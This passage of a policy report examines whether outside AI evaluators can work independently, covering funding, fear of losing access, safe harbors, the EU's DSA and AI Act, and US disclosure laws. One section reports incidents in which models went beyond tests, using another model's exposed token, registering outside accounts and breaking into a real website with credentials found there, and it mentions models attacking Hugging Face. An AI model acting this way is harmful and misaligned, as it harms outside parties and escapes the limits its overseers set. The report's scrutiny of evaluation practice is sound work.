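Comparing published AI evaluations by funding would not settle whether payment softens reports. Developers may pay for different kinds of tests from those that evaluators do for free, so a difference in results could come from the tests. There are also too few published evaluations. If unpaid evaluators reported a serious concern in 60% of assessments and payment lowered this to 50%, a study would need about 390 assessments of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. An experiment like the forensic one would be easier. Researchers could give many evaluators the same transcripts, vary only who they say is paying, and compare the reports.

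### Who can afford to evaluate

Refusing developers' money can leave an organization too poor to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues describe significant financial and capacity problems among outside evaluators, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that small organizations are especially vulnerable to becoming dependent on the companies they assess. METR can keep its strict rule because foundations and wealthy individuals support it. A new evaluator without such donors may have to accept company fees or forgo testing the most expensive models.

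Adan and colleagues examined this inequality in twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025. They distinguished between deciding what to test and controlling the compute, data, funding and model access needed to test it. They counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasted, but counted API credits only partly because a provider can withdraw them. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and test questions while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure. Projects that designed their own tests without controlling the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

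That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the definition of independence already included being able to continue without a provider's approval. The twelve projects were also those with enough public documentation to study, so they may not be typical. The division of labor is easier to verify. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents by an international network of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. In all three of the network's published exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models, even though most of the other members came from wealthy countries, so scarce resources in Africa cannot fully explain the pattern.

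The dangers that testing finds depend partly on who runs the tests. A team in London may not recognize that a model has helped to write a convincing scam in Kiswahili, and a Kenyan team that can recognize it may be unable to repeat the test on the next model. Testing in less common languages also often costs more, because providers charge by the token and models often break text in those languages into more tokens. If a Kiswahili prompt takes twice as many tokens as its English equivalent, the same credits buy half as many trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is twice as high.

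## Do researchers hold back for fear of losing access or being punished?

An evaluator may skip a test it can afford, or withhold the result, because it fears losing access to a developer's unreleased models. A researcher with only an ordinary account may fear losing that account or being sued. This fear has a chilling effect when it stops people from doing or publishing lawful, useful work.

### Why silence is hard to measure

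Duflo and colleagues remeasured pollution at plants in Gujarat and showed that auditors had underreported it. A chilling effect on AI evaluators can't be checked this way. If an evaluator decides against a test, there is no result to check, and if it drops a finding, perhaps only a few colleagues ever know. We would therefore expect a published record with no sign of fear whether none of the evaluators were afraid or all of them were.

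Surveys can ask researchers what work they have abandoned. People with a grievance are more likely to answer, which inflates the figures. But people who have left the field never see the questionnaire, and some of the most fearful won't put their fears in writing, which lowers them. Counting publications before and after a crackdown avoids these problems, but a crackdown often also changes prices and the supply of data, so a drop in publications may have little to do with fear.

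Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo was in a position to see this, but he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and we can't tell from his account how many papers were affected. OpenAI did not comment.

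### A model of the decision to publish

A simple model helps to show which findings fear would remove. Let *B* be the benefit of publishing a finding, as the evaluator judges it, including the value to the public and the credit to the evaluator. Let *q* be the chance that publishing costs the evaluator its access, and *V* the value of that access. An evaluator who considers nothing else publishes if:

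*B* > *q* × *V*

Dividing both sides by *q* gives a break-even point of *B*/*q*, and the evaluator publishes as long as its access is worth less than that. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Finding | Benefit (*B*) | Chance of losing access (*q*) | Break-even (*B*/*q*) | Access worth 50 | Access worth 60 | Access worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | 1% | 200 | Published | Published | Published |
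| Moderate | 8 | 15% | 53 | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| Serious | 25 | 30% | 83 | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Severe | 80 | 40% | 200 | Published | Published | Published |

As access becomes more valuable, researchers stop publishing moderate findings first, then severe ones. They keep publishing minor findings because those annoy nobody. Moderate findings are the mildest that a developer would really mind, so publishing them is much riskier than publishing minor ones, but the benefit is still small. Publishing a severe finding has ten times the benefit of publishing a moderate one, with less than three times the risk.

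The order in which findings disappear depends on these numbers. If the risk rose in proportion to the benefit, all four findings would have the same break-even point and disappear together. The survival of the most severe findings depends less on the numbers. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, the expected loss cannot exceed *V*, so an evaluator will publish any finding that matters more than its access, even if it is certain to lose that access.

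An evaluator can also publish a softer version. Suppose access is worth 60, and careful wording cuts the benefit of publishing the serious finding from 25 to 12 and the risk of losing access from 30% to 5%. The plain version then has a net value of 25 − 18 = 7, and the softer one 12 − 3 = 9. The evaluator would publish the plain version if it were the only option, but it prefers the softer one. Evaluators can therefore start softening findings at a risk well below the level that would make them stay silent, and readers have little chance of noticing.

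The decision depends on what the evaluator believes about *q*, so evaluators can be nervous even if the developer would never retaliate, and one visible punishment can make all of them more cautious. The model also leaves out the consequences of being caught. An evaluator whose colleagues learn that it withheld a finding may lose the credibility that made developers want it, which is a reason to publish.

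### Researchers who studied X

The best-known attempt to count abandoned projects concerns X. In September 2023, seven months after the company announced the end of free access to its data, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers. Reuters had requested the survey and reported the results that November. The researchers listed 151 projects, about 69% of which had been canceled (30), stalled (47) or moved to another platform (27). The other 47 were continuing. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data.

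X's new prices would have forced some teams to stop whether or not they were afraid, so the 69% doesn't measure fear. The coalition campaigns for access to platform data, so the people it reached may have been unusually worried or affected. The survey shows that many respondents were afraid and that many projects had ended, but not how many ended because of fear.

The obvious source of the fear was a lawsuit that X filed on July 31, 2023, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticized the company for leaving hate speech online. X accused the center of scraping its site in breach of X's terms of service, and of using another organization's login to get data from Brandwatch, a social media monitoring company. X demanded at least tens of millions of dollars for the advertising it said it had lost. It did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to show that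 the center's reports were false.

Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and that X might also have wanted to deter other critics.

The dismissal will have reassured some researchers, but the center spent eight months as a defendant before it won. Adding a legal risk to the model shows why this matters. If *ℓ* is the chance of a lawsuit and *L* the cost of defending it, the evaluator publishes only if:

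*B* > *q* × *V* + *ℓ* × *L*

A researcher who sees a 2% chance of a suit that would cost $500,000 to defend faces an expected cost of $10,000, even if they are certain to win. That could exceed the whole budget of a small academic project. The ruling also depended partly on X's attempt to recover losses caused by advertisers' reactions to the reports, so it does not protect everyone who breaks a platform's terms to collect data. Companies also have cheaper options than suing. Facebook, for example, disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the NYU Ad Observatory.

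### What AI companies' terms prohibit

Researchers who test AI models without an invitation face similar risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven leading generative AI developers' policies and how they gave researchers access and enforced their rules. None offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a summary by several of the same researchers, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could help an enemy of the United States. The obvious test is to try to get around the model's safety training, but the companies' terms forbade this, so the researcher would risk a ban or even legal action. Yet many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

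In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the governor of California, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also concluded that terms of service suppress research by threatening the people who do it. Their report relies on the earlier research, and two of its writers, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, also co-wrote the Stanford summary, so it does not independently confirm the earlier conclusion.

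Companies have enforced these rules. The image generator company Midjourney suspended the accounts of Reid Southen, a film concept artist, after he showed that its model could reproduce images from well-known films. Southen published his results anyway and later joined Longpre and colleagues as a co-author. His case concerned copyright rather than dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they suspend researchers, and a suspension is not necessarily retaliation. An automated system that bans accounts for asking about nerve agents cannot easily distinguish a chemist testing the model's safeguards from someone who wants the answer.

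A ban can do more damage to research on AI than to research on social networks. Public posts are visible to many people, so a banned researcher can sometimes find another way to see them. A chatbot's answers go only to the person who asked, and studying them requires an account. The researcher could use a colleague's account, but this would probably also break the terms of service.

In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies to protect good-faith evaluation. Longpre and colleagues were among the organizers. The signatures show broad support for such protection, but not how many signatories had dropped a project out of fear.

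### OpenAI's review of outside testing

Invited evaluators do not face the same risk of an automatic ban, but they need the developer to approve their methods. In the summer of 2026, two accidents gave OpenAI a reason to look at those methods more closely.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed both accidents on August 4. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute had asked models to break into a simulated network. The institute had turned on internet access so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. It had also turned off the filters that block help with cyberattacks. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another company's model had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute had named several systems as out of bounds but had not told the models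 how they could use the internet.

The second accident happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The made-up name of one target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site and used credentials it found there.

OpenAI responded that it would review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks, but it did not announce stricter rules. The review would include how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, how evaluators should isolate and monitor their tests, and when they should stop. Three days later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised outside testers "recommended security controls" for risky evaluations of its models and said it would work with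 government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test Astra. Neither post mentioned any change to what evaluators may publish.

The accidents harmed or endangered outsiders, so a review was reasonable, but it could discourage strong tests. To find out what a model can do, evaluators need permissions such as internet access and disabled filters. An evaluator that expects a long approval process, or blame if something goes wrong, may ask for a safer, weaker test. That test would be less likely to detect problems, even if no one suppressed a finding, and readers would see only the report on the weaker test. There is no evidence that this has happened.

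The episode is also mild evidence against a chilling effect. Both organizations told OpenAI about their accidents, even though this gave it grounds to restrict their access, and the UK institute published its own account. But the incidents would have been hard to hide, since the models had reached real accounts and a real website. A government institute also has less to fear from a developer than a private company that needs the developer's business.

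### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need the help of a developer's employees as well as its permission, and the employees have more to lose. In October 2026, three safety researchers who had worked at OpenAI said their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. One of them had been the company's main contact for an outside evaluator.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that they had six days, and that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter of September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the evaluators' requests. Representative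 Greg Casar pointed out in another letter that METR had left open whether the attack was "part of a broader pattern".

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for that investigation. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

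The three published a four-page letter on October 8 denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and each gave an account on X. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, that she had later asked for the access to be removed, and that she had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and had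 kept his managers informed. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI said the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and called the conduct a breach of trust. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation. But OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

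Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company had reason to worry about leaks because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes an October 29 letter from 20 House Democrats, led by Casar. They wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. People use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and it deletes the messages that might have shown which reason applied here.

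The public record does not show what information the three shared, whether they broke a rule, or whether OpenAI treats other employees who break it the same way. Korbak says OpenAI objected to his communication with METR. That could be true without his dismissal being retaliation, if he passed on something METR had no permission to see. He may also have broken a rule and been dismissed for something OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less critical. All three had called publicly in September for slower AI development or raised safety concerns. As of October 11, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either side's account. The House Democrats asked for answers by November 13 on what the three had shared, with whom, why it was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

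An unexplained dismissal can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if it was justified. Employees who know only that a colleague talked to METR and lost his job may stop talking to METR. If they knew exactly which document he had leaked, they could avoid doing the same and otherwise carry on as before. Companies often have good legal reasons not to discuss dismissals, and OpenAI could hardly publish the information it wanted to protect. It could still have told its remaining staff, in general terms, which kinds of contact with evaluators were safe, but it is not known whether it did.

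The lawmakers' letter gives an example of the information evaluators might lose. It cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. An outside evaluator who heard such a warning would know where to look.

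So far, the main evidence that OpenAI's employees have gone quiet is the dismissed researchers' own statements. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or severely limiting what outside auditors could see. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI announced new assessments by METR, though their scope is narrow, and the company restricts whom some assessors may talk to. Those restrictions may be unrelated to the dismissals.

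The law would probably not have protected the three. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, of the research organization LawAI, who explained that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who go to private organizations or the press. Bullock thought disclosures to private groups probably should not be protected, and he withheld judgment on the dismissals until more was known. If he is right about the law, an employee with a safety concern is better protected when telling a state attorney general than when telling the evaluator the company has invited in.

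### Evaluators who published anyway

Evaluators have repeatedly published findings unwelcome to developers, and fear does not appear to have kept METR or Apollo Research from speaking. METR has criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports, and Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI's limits while its pilot was still under way.

Developers' treatment of METR after it criticized them is stronger evidence than the criticism itself. Anthropic gave METR far deeper access five months after METR's critical review of May 2026, and OpenAI invited it back after its report on Hugging Face. In the model's terms, *q* appears to have been low for METR. METR has some protection because a developer that shut out such a prominent critic would attract attention and suspicion. A small university group lacks that protection because few people would notice if its next application for access went unanswered.

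A list of damaging reports is weaker evidence that evaluators speak freely than it seems, because evaluators who feared losing access would still publish their most damaging findings. Suppose evaluators make 100 findings, of which 50 are minor, 30 moderate, 15 serious and five severe. With the numbers in the table, they publish all 100 if access is worth 50, but only 55 if it is worth 100. Those 55 include all five severe findings. Evaluators publish damaging results in both cases, so checking only whether such results appear would not reveal the 45 missing findings.

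Moderate criticisms are therefore better evidence of candor than dramatic ones. METR has published several, including its objections to how Anthropic counted one missing survey answer and to the company's wording "less than two". A cautious evaluator could have left out either point without anyone noticing. This suggests METR held back little about Anthropic, at least on these subjects. It is weak evidence about the candor of evaluators that are smaller, need the income or publish less often, which the model predicts would be the most cautious.

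### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects researchers who act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds, for two different fears:

- A legal safe harbor is a commitment not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules, such as giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it.
- A technical safe harbor protects their accounts from suspension. An independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance so that the company does not choose its own critics, and anyone suspended by mistake could appeal.

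The idea of a safe harbor comes from computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and promise not to sue them. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbors for security research, which covers problems such as stolen passwords or exposed data. These did not clearly cover testing whether a model gives dangerous advice or discriminates. After seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, OpenAI widened its promise to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the boundaries remained unclear. In February 2025, the Stanford summary found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

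Public authorities in the United States have not removed these risks for researchers. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other flaws. The office recommended against it in October 2024, concluding that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from that law. Even with an exemption, companies could still have closed researchers' accounts.

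The reliability of a voluntary safe harbor depends on the company offering it. Longpre and colleagues noted that Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, so a researcher could not know in advance whether the promise would apply. The company can also withdraw the promise, and it cannot waive other people's rights. If a researcher's test damages a stranger's website, as Irregular's did, the stranger could still sue.

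Companies also have reason to worry that people who want help with a cyberattack could call themselves researchers, and that a published method for getting around one model's safeguards often works on others. Bommasani and colleagues note that this overlap makes it important to warn other developers as well as the one whose model was tested. Vetting researchers in advance would keep out some impostors, but it would also exclude many of the ordinary users whose numbers and variety make outside testing valuable.

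In the publication model, a legal safe harbor lowers the expected cost of a lawsuit, and a technical one lowers the risk of losing an ordinary account. A graduate student who studies public models would benefit from both. METR and Apollo would gain much less, because they risk losing access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. A developer can stop inviting an evaluator without suing it or closing its accounts, and no safe harbor for researchers obliges the developer to renew the invitation.

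These proposals also do not cover a developer's own employees, who have to rely on whistleblower law. Bommasani and colleagues point out that such laws often protect only reports of illegal conduct, but releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of a wider range of risks, and ask whether contractors should be covered too. Such a law would help evaluators only if it protected what employees tell them, which would be contentious, given Bullock's doubts about private disclosures.

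## What does a legal right of access change?

A legal right of access obliges a company to give researchers access, whereas a safe harbor only protects them from punishment. The European Union created such a right for researchers in 2022 with Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services. Laws on AI mostly give access to a regulator instead, or only require developers to publish information.

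### How Article 40 works

Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and had listed about 25 by 2026. Researchers can use the right only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

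Paragraph 12, which has applied since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give them access "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, in real time. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, and ask for no more than their research needs.

Paragraph 4 covers data that is not public, such as records of which posts a platform demoted. The company does not decide who gets this data. The procedure has five steps:

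1. A researcher at a research organization applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, through an online portal.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the researcher and the project. A coordinator elsewhere can accept the application but gives only an opinion.
3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
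4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would create serious weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
5. The researcher gets the data, and the coordinator checks that they keep to the conditions.

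*Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson, adds that a dispute can go to mediation, that a platform can appeal, and that the coordinator can withdraw access at any time. Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on applications for 15 of the 25 services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

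Researchers could not use paragraph 4 until October 29, 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules for it, called a delegated act, came into force. The rules let platforms suggest how researchers should handle sensitive data, but the coordinator decides. AI developers usually make that decision themselves.

### The first applications for non-public data

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for data that included reports from users and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026, after about 80 working days. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) write in *If at first you don't succeed* that it failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved that they were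 eligible researchers, although both work full time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that decided the case.

The applicants blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the application like a request for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure under Irish law and required help from their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance.

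Other applicants had little more success. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), and *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access. Regulators had still approved none by mid-September, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Many applications were still under review, but the route had produced no data nearly eleven months after it opened.

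No approved request had reached the platforms, so they did not cause this delay by refusing access. Having a regulator decide on access, rather than the company, protects researchers from a company that prefers friendly ones, but it adds a slow and demanding approval process. AI evaluators who test models before release could not work to this timetable. The eighty working days cover only the decision to grant access, and they are four times as long as the EU's Code of Practice suggests for an entire evaluation.

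### The fine on X

In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which should have been simpler to obtain because anyone could read the posts they were asking for.

The reasoning behind the decision became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026), who both work for organizations that promote researchers' access, describe its contents in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. In the first five months that paragraph 12 applied, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it was accepting 4.7% of them. X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time.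 They sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave applicants two weeks to reply to them.

X also rejected researchers outside the EU and argued that a project had to be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. The Commission disagreed on both points. Under its reading, a researcher in the United States who collects posts about elections worldwide can qualify if the work helps to explain a threat to elections in Europe. The Commission also held that X could not charge for access or forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. Its view on scraping would have partly helped the NYU Ad Observatory, though that project also copied ads that Facebook showed only to particular users.

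X gave approved researchers access equivalent to a plan it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month, so its earlier argument that confidentiality was at stake is hard to believe.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms of service. It has until January 2027 to make these changes, more than three years after the duty began, and an outside audit will follow. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had found the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission clarified some requirements and accepted the plan anyway.

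X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On September 24, 2026, the US government applied to join the case on X's side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said the Commission had a solid case and would defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

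In October 2025, the Commission also issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to request public data and often left them with partial or unreliable results. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer, and it carries no fine.

### Suing for access

Researchers have also gone to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a German nonprofit, wanted X's data to study online debate before Germany's election of February 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that less than 72 hours after DRI and another nonprofit sued, a Berlin court ordered X to provide the data. The court lifted the order after a hearing in May. According to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, the judges agreed that DRI could demand data under the DSA but did not find the urgency that a temporary order requires, because DRI had waited too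 long before suing and the election was over by the time of the hearing.

DRI tried again before Hungary's April 2026 election. It set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court ruled that the case should not be heard in Germany, because X has its EU base in Ireland. DRI appealed, and on February 17 Berlin's higher court ordered X to give it public data without quota limits until June 30. The judges rejected X's arguments that only individuals could count as researchers and that DRI was an activist organization.

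In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the two nonprofits, say they believe this is the first time a court anywhere has recognized that researchers themselves have a right to access platform data. The ruling on location also matters, because few research projects can afford a lawsuit in Ireland. But German courts do not have to follow it, and Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court at all.

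Researchers with an enforceable right of access are freer to publish, since a company can no longer withdraw access just because it dislikes a finding. The right does less to ensure that researchers get access in time. DRI lost its first case because of delay and won its second about two months before the vote, after two rounds in court and with support from a law firm.

### What the data still leaves out

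A researcher with access may still get incomplete data about the platform. Meta and TikTok have the most developed tools for accessing public data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) compared what those tools return with what test accounts saw. TikTok's tool provides 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser. New content takes up to four days to appear in the tools, so researchers never see Instagram Stories, which vanish after 24 hours. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all.

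The missing posts are not a random sample. In the earlier TikTok test by Bekavac and Mayer, 54% of political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79% of the rest. If 20% of the posts people saw were political, then of every 1,000 posts, 108 political ones and 632 others would remain. A researcher who arrived late would conclude that about 15% were political, even though nobody had denied them access.

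X's commitments do little to solve this problem. It promised to provide "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate". It also agreed that its terms would not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping, but that commitment does not prevent it from blocking their scraping software. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare what X's API returns with what users see. If the auditor only confirms that X has an application form and charges no fee, X could pass the audit while supplying badly incomplete data.

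### The Commission's power over AI models

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, gives independent researchers no right like Article 40. It gives one to the Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can do many kinds of task, in either of two situations:

- The developer's documents do not show whether it is obeying the law.
- The Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the panel of independent scientists that advises it.

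The Commission can demand access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and they must be independent of every AI developer. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Because the power is so new, there is little record of its use.

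On paper, a legal right of access removes two of the ways dependence can skew findings. The developer cannot choose a friendly evaluator, and an expert appointed by the Commission does not need the developer's goodwill to get access again. How much the experts could detect depends on what "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 covers. The phrase seems broad enough to include access to activations and fine-tuning, but the article mentions neither, and a developer could dispute both.

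The power also has a gap where evaluators most want access, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is therefore doubtful whether the Commission could have demanded access to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

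### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them for systemic risks, but does not say whether outsiders must take part. Its preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

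Developers who signed must have qualified outside evaluators test the model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, developers must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its reasoning text, and to a version with few safeguards. They must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test responsibly. They cannot delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would increase the risk. These rules are close to the safe harbor that researchers have asked AI companies for, and they set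 a limit on delays that OpenAI's 2026 agreements with its assessors do not mention.

The developer still chooses the evaluators, and how deeply they can look depends on how words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" are interpreted. The 20 business days are only an example of sufficient time, so the much shorter windows that METR and Apollo Research had in 2026 were not clear breaches. The developer is the first to judge what is appropriate, and the requirement has force only if the Commission is prepared to disagree. The X case suggests that such a disagreement can take years.

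### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to give outside evaluators access. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use outside evaluators, and with each new frontier model they must report the extent to which outsiders helped assess its catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it.

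Some of SB 53's disclosure rules are still useful. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The duty to describe redactions resembles the right to disclose them that METR negotiated with Anthropic. SB 53 also covers models that developers use internally, which the AI Act barely does. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from these models, but the state has no right to test the claims in those summaries.

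New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and also does not give evaluators access. However, it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new state office will oversee the developers.

Disclosure can still influence access indirectly. If a company has to publish that no outsider tested its latest model, customers and journalists can ask why. That pressure works on companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are also the ones most likely to have invited evaluators already.

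### Government institutes and the White House Accord

Governments also test models without a legal right to do so. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent. Developers have reason to cooperate because these institutes can offer what a nonprofit cannot, including staff with security clearances and classified knowledge of weapons. But official status has not always brought the institutes more testing time. The UK institute had as little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Apollo did.

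The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

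Audits under the DSA show the risk of letting companies hire their own auditors. The DSA requires large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. X told the Commission that its auditor had reached a positive conclusion about its public archive of advertisements. The European Commission (2026) found X in breach, noting that the same auditor had been unable to get into the archive through X's API, although the law requires such access. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X received the only critical report in the first round of audits and then switched to another firm. AI companies' auditors will be in the same position unless someone with authority rechecks their work, as was done through back-checks in Gujarat.

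| Arrangement | Who gets access | If the company refuses | Who decides what to publish |
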